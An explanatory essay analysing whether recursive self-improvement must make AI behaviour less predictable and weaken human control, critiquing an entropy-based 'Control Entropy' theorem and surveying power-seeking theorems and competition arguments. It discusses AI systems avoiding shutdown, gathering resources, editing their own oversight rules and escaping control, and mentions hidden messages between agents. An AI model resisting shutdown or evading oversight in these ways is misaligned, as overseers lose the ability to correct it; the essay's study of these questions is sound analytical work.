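# Does recursive self-improvement necessarily widen an AI system's autonomous behaviour and weaken human control?

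## What exactly is claimed, and where does the claim come from?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's gains in ability help to produce its next gains, whether or not people take part. A coding model that speeds up the engineers who build its successor is a mild case. Systems that design, train and test their successors with nobody checking would be an extreme one. Some arguments about catastrophic risk rest on the assumption that each round necessarily makes the system's autonomous behaviour more varied, and so harder for people to predict and therefore to direct. An unsigned paper, online by April 2026, stated this assumption as a theorem about entropy. Few people have probably read it, but the underlying idea is common, and the formal version makes it easier to see which premises the idea depends on.

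### From Good's machine to today's loops

The classic argument for runaway improvement comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good argued that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

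The explosion and the loss of control were separate matters from the start. Good regarded the explosion as certain once the machine existed, but treated control as a proviso. He did see that later machines would be hard to foresee, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" But that doubt is about how the machines will work internally, and a person can know what a machine will do without knowing its design.

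Later writers retold the argument in different ways. Chalmers's *The Singularity* kept Good's picture of successive generations, each creating a more intelligent one. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes machines becoming smart enough to make themselves smarter, which suggests a single program editing its own code. The difference matters for control because people can test a separate successor before they run it, but may not have that chance with a program that edits itself while running.

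Recent work mostly no longer assumes a single program that improves itself. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) state that recursive improvement can take place across a research arrangement of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, rather than through one AI rewriting itself, provided that the improvements of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use "intelligence recursion" for the fully autonomous case, in which a population of AIs designs the next generation. They give the example of one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace and is then copied 10,000 times. They point out that even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

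Surveys of the technical literature define recursive self-improvement in similar ways. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) counts a system as recursively self-improving if it takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications, and then uses the revised system for further work and further improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) requires that a retained change alter how the next improvement comes about. By that test, a chatbot that corrects a draft but doesn't retain the correction does not qualify, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine does, because it modifies its own agent code, tests the result and stores promising variants for later rounds.

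Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorted them partly by who validates each improvement. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person reviews every change. In a human-on-the-loop system, an automatic signal, such as a test suite, drives the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. A closed loop has no human review. Almost all the work in the collection is human-on-the-loop, and nearly all of it is what they call bounded, meaning that the system improves against a fixed, external standard that it cannot rewrite. *CARE* (2026), a self-improvement loop for customer-service agents, is a typical case. The system automatically reviews its past conversations, traces its errors and trains on them, but a new version has to pass evaluation and deployment gates before it serves customers.

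Chen and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can see the practice of the leading AI companies only through what those companies publish, so the survey may miss the most advanced loops. The survey does show that recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense in which most researchers now use the term, includes many arrangements where people still decide which changes are accepted. A claim about what self-improvement *must* do to human control has to cover these arrangements too.

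### Entropy and what an overseer knows

Entropy measures average uncertainty. If a system's action A can take several values, and p(a) is the probability of each value a, then

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where the sum runs over all the possible values. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a single fair coin toss. (Some papers use natural logarithms and count in nats; a nat is about 1.44 bits.)

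Suppose a customer-service agent can grant a refund, refuse it, ask for a document or pass the case to a colleague. If all four actions are equally likely, H(A) is 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to find out which one the agent chose. Now suppose the agent's overseer gives one of two instructions, each half of the time. The agent grants or refuses the refund when told to "settle it now", and asks for a document or passes the case on when told to "keep it open", with the two actions equally likely in each case. An overseer who knows the instruction can rule out two of the four actions and has 1 bit of uncertainty left.

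That remaining bit is the conditional entropy, H(A|U). The letter U stands for the overseer's knowledge: what the responsible people know and have decided at a given time, including the instructions they gave. The amount by which this knowledge reduces the uncertainty is the mutual information, I(U;A), which in the example is also 1 bit. The three quantities always fit together:

H(A|U) = H(A) − I(U;A)

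Entropy depends on both the number of actions and how probability is distributed among them. If the agent granted the refund 97 per cent of the time and took each of the other three actions 1 per cent of the time, H(A) would fall to about 0.24 bits, although all four actions would remain possible. Mutual information does not show who influences whom. A bystander who overheard the instruction would have the same 1 bit of uncertainty as the overseer who gave it, despite having no control over the refund.

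### The theorem

*Control Entropy* is a paper on Juejin, a Chinese website for software developers. It names no author and shows no sign of peer review. The online copy is missing its formulas, so those below are reconstructed from the verbal definitions and the steps of the proof. The letters A and U were chosen for convenience.

The paper considers a human operator and an AI system at a series of decision points. A is the AI's "autonomous state", which the paper does not define further. U is the operator's "control-relevant cognitive state", which includes the operator's model of the AI, assessment of the situation and chosen action. (The abstract mentions only the operator's control actions.) Control entropy is H(A|U), the operator's remaining uncertainty about the AI. According to the paper, the operator has full control when control entropy is zero. When it equals H(A), the operator's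 knowledge does not help predict the AI, and the paper calls this complete loss of control.

The theorem has two conditions. One is that the AI undergoes recursive self-improvement, "so that" H(A) does not decrease. The other is that the operator does no sustained alignment work, meaning continued effort to keep the system understood and on its intended goals. Under these conditions control entropy never falls from one time step to the next:

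H(A|U) at time t+1 ≥ H(A|U) at time t

The proof uses the identity above, by which any change in H(A|U) equals the change in H(A) minus the change in I(U;A). Under the self-improvement condition, H(A) cannot fall. For I(U;A), the paper uses the data-processing inequality, a standard result that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. If every processing step in the AI can only preserve or destroy what the operator knows about it, then I(U;A) cannot rise, so H(A|U) cannot fall. This use of the inequality is open to objection, because an operator who keeps watching the system keeps receiving new information.

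The customer-service agent shows how the two terms can offset each other. Suppose the agent improves until it chooses evenly among eight actions, so that H(A) rises from 2 bits to 3. If the overseer's knowledge still removes only 1 bit, the remainder rises from 1 bit to 2. If the overseer has meanwhile learned enough to remove 2 bits, the remainder stays at 1 bit.

The theorem does not show that self-improvement raises entropy. It asserts the connection with the words "so that", and the only support is a remark in the proof that the AI's autonomous state space expands through recursive improvement. The state space is the set of values that A could take, whether or not the system ever takes them. A larger state space allows higher entropy but does not guarantee it, as the example of the agent that nearly always grants the refund shows.

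A corollary adds alignment work back in. Control entropy then changes at a rate equal to its spontaneous growth minus the rate of alignment work:

rate of change of H(A|U) = σ − W

Here σ is how much control entropy would grow if nobody intervened, and W is the work people do to reduce it. Control entropy can fall for a while if W exceeds σ. If the most work people can sustain is less than σ, control entropy rises whatever they do.

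To show that the danger is near, the paper estimates how much information an operator could process during one AI improvement cycle. It multiplies a human being's conscious processing capacity, about 50 bits per second, by the length of the cycle, which gives a threshold of about 30 million bits for a one-week cycle. It estimates that a GPT-4-class model has a Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that would reproduce it) about ten thousand times greater than this threshold, and concludes that no operator could comprehend the system within a cycle, even in principle. But overseers rarely need a description of the whole model. In the refund example, 2 bits are enough to report the agent's choice completely, however many parameters the model has. The paper itself describes its numbers as order-of-magnitude calculations that still need experiments with human subjects. Its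 thermodynamic language also adds little to the case, since by its own account the minimum energy that losing control requires is vanishingly small.

The paper's conclusion is more guarded than its mathematics might suggest. It states, "We do not claim that human displacement by AI is inevitable," because people can and do work to slow or temporarily reverse the loss of control. On this reading, the theorem says that control does not improve without upkeep. A few paragraphs later, however, the paper makes the much stronger claim that alignment work must scale with the growth of the AI's complexity, and that recursive self-improvement "systematically violates" this condition. It gives no proof of this stronger claim, which is the one that would turn a warning about neglect into a claim that effort is bound to fall short.

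*Control Entropy* is one of a few papers that make similar claims. The form of its rate equation comes from T. Fadli's "Second Law of Intelligence" (2025), which states that an unconstrained AI system spontaneously drifts from its intended goals, and its "ethical entropy" rises, unless continuous alignment work counteracts this. *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to measure this drift by sorting model behaviour into categories, and presents the results as support for the law. Even if the measurement is sound, it measures distance from intended goals, not what an overseer can predict. *Control Entropy* presents the link between the two entropies as an unproved conjecture. *Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework* (2026) goes further, proposing a law that disorder in systems of AI agents grows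 exponentially, S(t) = S₀e^(αt), and basing on it a set of engineering components meant to counter that growth.

### The informal view

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued without any of this formalism that better AI is harder to predict. He wrote that AIs' ability to significantly enhance themselves would make them "far more unpredictable" and, more generally, that AIs become more unpredictable, opaque and autonomous as they become more capable. His evidence is mainly the history of AI methods. Engineers could inspect the explicit rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, whereas deep-learning systems acquire their own internal features, and large language models have shown abilities that their developers did not anticipate.

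This is evidence of a trend towards opacity. It is weaker evidence about self-improvement, because human researchers made each of those changes of method to improve performance. Hendrycks also argues that competition selects for systems with fewer constraints, which is a reason to expect the trend to continue. He concludes only that AIs *could* evolve beyond human control if it does.

Hendrycks and colleagues are more pessimistic about the fully autonomous case. They warn that a fast feedback loop might accelerate beyond human comprehension and oversight, and they judge loss of control to be highly likely, and the default outcome, if people start a full-throttle recursion with today's safeguards. This is a strong claim about what tends to happen under particular conditions, and it leaves open whether slower loops or better safeguards would turn out differently. The paper also recommends a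 continual process of control rather than a one-off technical solution.

Sienicki and Sienicki accept much of the worry but reject the claim that recursive self-improvement necessarily widens AI autonomy and weakens human control. They describe a "capability-control gap", the difference between what AI systems can do and what developers, governments and technical safeguards can understand, constrain and interrupt. The gap widens if capability grows faster than control. Recursive improvement could cause that, but it could also improve evaluation and defence, so its net effect "cannot be assumed in advance". A widening gap also doesn't prove that control is already inadequate, since the existing safeguards may have been stronger than necessary.

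### The four steps

The argument from recursive self-improvement to weaker human control takes four steps, whether it is stated formally or informally. It shows that this result is *necessary* only if every step holds in every case. One sound counterexample to any step defeats the claim of necessity, though the argument could still be right about what usually happens, or about what happens when people are careless.

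1. Recursive self-improvement raises H(A), or at least never lowers it. This is the non-decrease assumption. An agent that acquires new tools may well become more varied in its behaviour. An agent that learns the correct response to each kind of case may become less so. Much also depends on what A stands for, which may be a single action, a long plan or the contents of the model itself.

2. Higher H(A) raises H(A|U). It does so only if the overseer's information about the system grows more slowly than the system's variety. Instructions, testing and monitoring all add to that information, and the question is whether they can keep pace.

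3. Higher H(A|U) means less control. *Control Entropy* builds this into its definition, by treating the ability to predict an AI and the ability to influence it as one thing. The bystander who overhears the instruction already shows that prediction can exist without influence. The argument needs the converse to fail as well: people who cannot forecast an action must also be less able to observe, judge, correct and stop the system, which are the abilities that make up human oversight.

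4. The decline is monotonic, so that no round of improvement ever gives control back. In the theorem this holds only while alignment work is zero, and the paper's own corollary allows reversals once people do enough of it. Any real development programme includes some testing and correction, and for such a programme the theorem alone cannot fix even the direction of change. That depends on how the work compares with the growth it has to offset.

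## What is an AI's "autonomous state", and which entropy is supposed to grow?

*Control Entropy* uses the letter A for several things. Its definition of control entropy concerns uncertainty about the AI's behaviour. It also says that H(A) is zero for a deterministic AI and highest when the AI uses its "full decision repertoire" uniformly, which suggests that A is a decision. The proof relies on an expanding state space, and the numerical estimates concern the complexity of the whole model. One of these quantities can rise while another falls as a system improves, so the assumption that entropy does not decrease may be true of one and false of another.

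### More options can mean less entropy

Suppose the customer-service agent starts with its four actions equally likely, whatever the case, so that its entropy is 2 bits. After an improvement it has 16 actions, but in any given case it takes the best one with probability 0.97 and each of the other 15 with probability 0.002. The entropy is now

H(A) = −0.97 log₂ 0.97 − 15 × 0.002 log₂ 0.002 ≈ 0.04 + 0.27 = 0.31 bits

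The state space has quadrupled, but the entropy has fallen by more than four-fifths. The extra actions raised only the maximum possible entropy, from 2 bits to 4. With 16 actions, the entropy would exceed the original 2 bits only if the agent took its best action less than about 71 per cent of the time (with the other 15 still equally likely).

That calculation is for a single case. Suppose customers bring 16 kinds of case, all equally common, and each has a different best action. After the improvement, someone who doesn't know which case has come in would find all 16 actions equally likely, so their uncertainty about the agent's action would be 4 bits. For someone who can read the case, it would be 0.31 bits. Before the improvement, it would have been 2 bits for both. The improvement has therefore doubled the entropy over the whole caseload and reduced the entropy within each case, and either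 could be called H(A). The variation between cases comes from the customers, so the entropy within a case is probably the better guide to what the agent does by itself.

### What the state could be

The most literal reading of "state" is the model's code and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer who has the model file can read every number, so for that developer the entropy is zero. The developer is still uncertain which weights the next round of training will produce. Measuring that uncertainty would take a probability distribution over possible training runs, and nobody could estimate one over billions of numbers from the few large runs a company can afford. The entropy of the weights would also be a poor guide to behaviour. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, cites work by Rügamer showing that uncertainty about a network's weights can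 persist when the function the network computes is fully known.

*Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (Cody, Shadab and colleagues, 2022) places a network's weights and training data in its "periphery", the part of a system that changes over time. Self-improvement changes the periphery, but a system can move from one known state to another without its state becoming more uncertain.

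The entropy of the next action is far easier to measure. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate the entropy directly. Researchers track the average of this entropy over many situations during training and call it policy entropy. An outsider who sees only the outputs can repeat a request many times and count the different answers.

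People usually worry more about a long course of action, such as a week of unsupervised research, than about a single action. The entropy of such a sequence is the entropy of the first step plus that of each later step, given the steps before it. Suppose the old agent could manage only three steps on its own, at 2 bits each, for a total of 6 bits. The improved agent takes 100 steps at 0.31 bits each, or about 31 bits. It is more predictable at each step but less predictable over the whole job. When improvement means working alone for longer, this is a strong argument for the non-decrease assumption, although total entropy could still fall if the system made almost no arbitrary choices.

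An observer cannot measure the entropy of such a sequence by counting how often each one occurs, because thirty-one bits corresponds to about two billion equally likely sequences and the same one would almost never appear twice. A developer with access to the model's probabilities can estimate it by running the agent many times and averaging −log₂ of the probability of each run. This estimate covers only the agent's own choices, and replies from customers and other software add more uncertainty.

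Many different sequences may lead to the same outcome. Cody and colleagues separate a system's outputs from outcomes in the world, and relate the two through the law of requisite variety. This is the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's principle that a regulator needs enough different responses to offset the disturbances it faces. With variety measured as entropy, it becomes

minimum H(outcomes) = max{H(disturbances) − H(responses), 0}

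Suppose customers bring eight equally common problems (3 bits of variety), each needing a different remedy. An agent that uses only two remedies, equally often, supplies 1 bit and leaves at least 2 bits of variety in the outcomes. An agent with eight remedies can reduce the variety in outcomes to zero and satisfy every customer. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (Gershenson, 2014) gives the similar example of an industrial robot that installs four types of screw and needs a wider range of responses to handle two more.

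So if A stands for outcomes, more varied behaviour can make entropy fall. But the formula sets only a minimum. A system may use its variety badly, or for something its overseers did not want. People can measure the outcomes they have decided to record, such as the share of complaints resolved, but nobody records every consequence.

Goals are the hardest candidate to observe. *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* presents its measure as entropy over "goals", but it calculates the spread of labels a classifier gives to responses. For each prompt, it collects 100 responses and sorts them into five categories, such as helpful and aligned, helpful but misaligned, and off-topic. A model that was helpful but misaligned every time would have zero entropy, because all its responses would fall into one category. Systems with different goals can also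 give the same answer, so the labels do not identify which goal produced a response.

### How finely to divide behaviour

The same study shows how much entropy depends on the grain, meaning how finely the observer distinguishes states. A coarser scheme of three categories, which merged the two kinds of helpful answer, lowered the estimates by 0.15 to 0.22 nats. That reduction is larger than the instruction-tuned models' average entropy under the five-category scheme, which was 0.12 nats.

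Splitting categories can raise entropy but never lower it. Suppose the improved agent words each reply in one of 1,024 equally likely ways. Its entropy is 0.31 bits if the observer records only the action and 10.31 bits if the observer also records the wording, although the customer gets the same refund either way. Both figures are correct. Someone responsible for the refund budget needs to know the action, whereas someone looking for hidden messages between AI agents needs to examine the wording.

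In thermodynamics, too, the principle that entropy does not decrease holds relative to a chosen way of grouping a system's microscopic states, and someone with finer control can violate it. *Control Entropy* therefore still has to choose its categories, even though it borrows the language of the second law.

### Randomness in the system and ignorance in the observer

A deterministic AI has zero entropy only for someone who knows the program and all its inputs and has the time to work out the result. For example, a language model at temperature zero always picks its most probable next token, so the same request should produce the same answer, but in practice it often does not.

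Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis by an AI company, traces the problem to rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of the additions. Someone who knew every request on the server could in principle work out each answer exactly, but an individual user cannot see the other requests, so the answers appear to vary for no reason.

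tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) reports that in the company's test, 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different answers, which first diverged at around the 103rd token. When the engineers kept the order of the calculations the same regardless of load, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes more generally that a richer model of a process may be able to explain what another model treats as irreducible noise.

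Ignorance can also be much harder to remove. A pseudorandom number generator is a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string of apparently random bits. If it stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output's Shannon entropy (the ordinary entropy used so far) is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines every bit of the output. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines a "time-bounded entropy" for observers with limited computing power. It proves that, for such an observer without the seed, the time-bounded entropy of a secure generator's output is close to its full length, here nearly a million bits.

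This result gives the worry about self-improvement a better basis than *Control Entropy* does. Deterministic processing cannot raise Shannon entropy, but it can raise time-bounded entropy, which matters because real overseers have limited computing power. The result shows only that a deterministic system can be unpredictable to them, not that improvement makes a system behave like a random number generator.

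Statisticians call randomness in the system aleatoric uncertainty and ignorance in the observer epistemic uncertainty. If Y is what the observer wants to predict, D is the data so far and J is a hidden fact about the system, the standard decomposition is

H(Y|D) = H(Y|J,D) + I(J;Y|D)

The first term on the right is the randomness that would remain even if the observer knew J. The last term is the ignorance that learning J would remove. Textbooks often define ignorance as the part that more data can reduce, and Young shows that this definition conflicts with the formula. In Young's construction, an observer can collect unlimited data under one condition, where every result is a coin toss unrelated to J, but wants to predict a result under another condition, where the result equals J. The uncertainty stays at 1 bit however much data the observer collects under the first condition, although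 one observation under the second would remove all of it.

Similarly, an overseer may learn nothing about how an agent will use a new payment tool by watching a million routine refunds, but might find out with one well-chosen test. If informative cases turn up only by chance, the number of cases the overseer has to watch to see one is inversely proportional to their frequency, so when one case in 10,000 is informative, the overseer has to watch about 10,000.

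### Why Kolmogorov complexity is a different quantity

*Control Entropy* estimates the Kolmogorov complexity of GPT-4, which is the length of the shortest program that would reproduce the model. This is a property of an individual object, so it is not an entropy, which is defined for a probability distribution. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that a source that sends only two possible messages has at most 1 bit of entropy, even if each message is enormously complex. Likewise, the output of a trillion-parameter model that can answer only yes or no has at most 1 bit of entropy per answer. For objects drawn from a computable distribution, the entropy is roughly the average Kolmogorov complexity, but the estimate in *Control Entropy* is for one model, with no distribution over models from which to take an average.

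Grünwald and Vitányi's *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2008) also explains that no program can compute the complexity in general. A compression program such as gzip gives an upper bound, but there is no general way to tell how close that bound is. For example, the digits of pi look random, but a short program can print as many of them as anyone wants.

*Control Entropy* derives its figure from GPT-4's estimated parameter count, with an allowance for redundancy. Finzi and colleagues warn that measuring the storage a network's weights need can greatly overestimate the information in them. Their example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play at board games without any human data. The rules of the games and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, and together with the random choices made in training, they would be enough to regenerate the large network. But a short description doesn't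 make the network easy to understand, because regenerating it would take immense computation.

Kolmogorov complexity also leads to a different conclusion about growth. If a system improves itself by a fixed deterministic procedure and takes in nothing from outside, its millionth version can be fully described as "start from the first version and apply the procedure a million times". Its complexity can therefore exceed that of the first version only by the length of the procedure and about 20 bits for the number of rounds, however capable the system becomes. Real systems also take in new data and test results, so their complexity can rise by more, but the definition doesn't imply that improvement must raise it substantially.

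### What a precise version must specify

A precise version of the non-decrease assumption must name the variable whose entropy is measured, such as the next action or the outcome of a whole job. It must also specify how finely that variable is divided into categories, and keep the same categories before and after the improvement. If the list grows from 4 categories to 16 as the agent's abilities grow, part of any measured change in entropy may come from the new list.

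Entropy depends just as much on the distribution of situations the agent faces. *Kolmogorov Complexity and Information Content* (2017) observes that Shannon's theory assumes the probabilities are available in advance. An agent that handles only routine refunds will show less variety than it would if it also handled fraud and legal threats. Entropy may therefore rise when a company gives an improved agent harder work, even if the agent's response to each kind of case has not changed.

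Finally, a precise version must specify what the observer knows, what they can test or watch, and how much computing power they have. For example, the observer could be a supervisor who can read each case and the agent's instructions but not its weights. The claim could then be that, over a fixed set of cases and with actions sorted into the same 16 categories throughout, this supervisor's uncertainty about the agent's next action never falls from one update to the next. A company could test that claim and might find that it holds for one agent but not another.

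## Why might self-improvement widen what an AI does by itself?

*Control Entropy* supports its central assumption, the non-decrease assumption, with little more than a remark about an expanding state space. Work on AI capabilities, reinforcement learning, evolution and alignment offers better arguments. Some of these show only that self-improvement can make what a system does by itself more varied, and others show that it tends to, but the assumption requires an argument that it must.

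### New tools and longer tasks

A more capable system usually has more actions to choose from. If a customer-service agent with four tools learns to use four more, the number of possible sequences of ten tool calls rises from 4¹⁰, about a million, to 8¹⁰, about a billion. The maximum entropy of such a sequence rises from 20 bits to 30. If the agent keeps its old tools, a new tool can only add to the set of possible plans.

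Systems also work on longer tasks than they used to. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the longest programming task a model can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives METR's estimates as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Claude Mythos Preview later reached about 16 hours.

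If the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the task, a 12-hour task has 180 times as many steps as a 4-minute one. Total entropy therefore rises with the longer task unless the average entropy per step falls at least 180-fold.

The figures have wide margins, however. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66. Lee points out that the test tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, unlike much real work. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus stresses that the estimates cover only software tasks and require success only half of the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5's task length is 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from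 OpenAI and Google show much shorter task lengths in everyday research than METR's chart suggests.

The success rate also affects entropy directly. If a system completes a task half of the time, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it will succeed. At 99 per cent success, the uncertainty falls to 0.08 bits. Improvement therefore makes the results of old tasks more predictable, but people often respond by giving the system harder tasks, whose results are less predictable.

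Using AI to develop AI may be speeding up that development. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI use but called that number very uncertain, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

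This argument shows that improvement tends to raise the entropy of whole jobs when people use it to give systems longer jobs. It shows that an increase is close to necessary only for the number of possible plans, which sets an upper limit on entropy but doesn't determine its actual value.

### When a system can change its own design

Most programs have parts that stay the same while they run, such as a rule that sends every refund above £50 to a person. A system that can edit its own code may change that rule, and the overseer can then no longer be sure which rule is in force. Hendrycks describes a hypothetical future in which AIs copy their code and change any part of it, perhaps thousands of times an hour. In this scenario, the systems that their programmers constrained least improve fastest and drift furthest from what people intended.

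The identity that links entropy and mutual information gives this worry a precise form. If D is the system's design, then

H(A) = H(A|D) + I(D;A)

While the design is fixed and known, I(D;A) is zero. Once the design can vary, that term can only stay at zero or rise.

But H(A|D), the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the design, can fall by more than I(D;A) rises. Suppose the old agent chose evenly among four actions, so its entropy was 2 bits. It then rewrites itself into one of two equally likely designs, one that always grants refunds and one that always refuses them. H(A|D) is now zero, so an overseer who reads the new code before it runs knows what the agent will do. I(D;A) is 1 bit, so the total entropy has fallen from 2 bits to 1.

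Self-modification can therefore raise entropy. It must do so if every possible new design is at least as varied in its behaviour as the old one and the new designs behave differently from each other. But an improved design need not be as varied in its behaviour as the old one. Also, if only one design could pass the test, the overseer would know which design comes next.

### Keeping options open

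Another argument is that AI systems with very different goals would benefit from the same things. An agent trying to make paperclips and an agent trying to cure a disease both do better if they have money, computing power and time, and both fail if someone switches them off. Philosophers call aims such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown instrumentally convergent, because they help with a wide range of final goals. If self-improving systems pursue these aims, they may widen their own room for action without anyone asking them to.

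Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this idea into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They model the world as a Markov decision process, with a finite set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities with which actions lead to new states. A reward function gives each state a score, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes total discounted reward.

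They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the greatest discounted reward an agent can collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of s itself, because the agent is already there. It averages over many possible reward functions, so power in this sense is the ability to do well at whatever goal the agent has.

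Turner's informal explanation, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, uses a small game. The player can eat candy, which ends the game, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug, and each of these three endings lasts forever. If every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, the state "candy" has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random draw. "Wait" has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. When the player cares a great deal about the future, waiting is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions because it leads to two of the three endings. Candy and waiting are equally likely to be optimal if only the next moment matters.

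The general proof relies on symmetry. If a reward function makes candy the best ending, swapping the rewards of candy and chocolate makes waiting the better choice. Every reward function that favours candy is therefore paired with one that favours waiting, so among all the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states, those that favour candy can never outnumber those that favour waiting. Turner and colleagues use "most" reward functions in this sense.

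The proof requires the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller one, up to a relabelling of states. The two choices must also lead into separate regions that the agent cannot reach in another way. A version for agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time compares only the states or cycles in which the agent can settle, which makes the match easier to find. If shutdown is a single state with no exit, and the agent could settle in several others, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

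*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised the lower bound on the proportion of reassignments that favour avoiding shutdown from half to three-quarters in one small environment. It also extended the theory from optimal agents to many other decision-makers whose objectives someone can redirect by changing a parameter.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, whereas real systems learn imperfect policies and observe only part of their environment. They also did not prove that power-seeking policies take power away from other agents. An optimal agent does not always prefer the more powerful state. In one of Turner's counterexamples, about 91 per cent of reward functions favour a dead end. In 2023 Turner added a note to his explanation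 calling it "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of the role reward functions play in training.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting reward functions. A person who would rather help an old woman across the road than rob her would rob her if the values of the two outcomes were swapped, but it does not follow that this person could easily have had the swapped values. Upbringing makes some values far more likely than others, and training may do the same for an AI. Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep for ever. By the same counting argument, most reward functions would then favour Dreamland. The danger has an easy remedy if agents would go there, but if they would regard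 Dreamland as no different from shutdown, then the number of states was a poor guide to their behaviour.

Some predictions about an agent are possible even when its goals are completely unknown. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) considers an agent that has randomly generated goals and maximises expected utility. If one option keeps open every prospect that another does and adds more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the added prospects would help with any goal at all, the agent is almost certain to choose it. This result is the closest in the debate to a claim of necessity. However, Tarsney adds that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs, so neither option counts as more powerful. The result is more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Even *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends the theorems about power-seeking,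 describes them as tendencies across possible goals, not facts about any particular agent.

So the theorems support "tends to", given agents that resemble ideal optimisers and goals that training has not shaped much. They also reduce an observer's uncertainty, or entropy, about one aspect of the agent's behaviour, because they predict it even when nobody knows what the agent wants. Suppose the agent could settle in any of 1,000 states, each equally likely to be the best for it, and one of them is shutdown. An observer can be 99.9 per cent sure that the agent will avoid shutdown, which leaves only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty on that point, but still has almost 10 bits of uncertainty about where the agent will end up.

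Empowerment is a related measure that comes from information theory. It is the greatest mutual information an agent could create between its actions and what it later senses:

empowerment = max I(A;S′)

where S′ is the later sensed state and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices. An agent with 16 actions that reliably lead to 16 different results has an empowerment of 4 bits. If all 16 lead to the same result, it has none. Because of the maximum, empowerment measures what an agent *could* bring about, and an agent with 4 bits of it may still take the same action every time.

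An AI can gain options without taking them from its overseers. The concept of empowerment also applies to people, and Turner and colleagues cite experiments in two-player games in which an AI that minimised the human player's empowerment behaved like an opponent, while one that maximised it was helpful.

### Competition and delegation

Developers may give a system more freedom, whatever its own inclinations. In Hendrycks's story, companies at first check an AI's work carefully, but after months without a serious mistake they drop the checks to save money. They then replace detailed instructions with open-ended goals, and give the AI access to bank accounts, authority over other AIs and the power to hire and dismiss staff. Companies that refuse to make these changes lose business to competitors that make them.

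Hendrycks adds that competition favours weaker constraints. An AI with the instruction "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option that a law-abiding AI has, and some others. It may rarely use the extra options, but it does better when one is profitable. This argument holds for an ideal planner, because removing a constraint leaves every earlier plan available and so can't lower the best result it can achieve. But real systems make mistakes, and a company that gives one access to its bank account may lose more than it gains. Customers, courts and insurers can also make a reckless system less profitable than a careful one.

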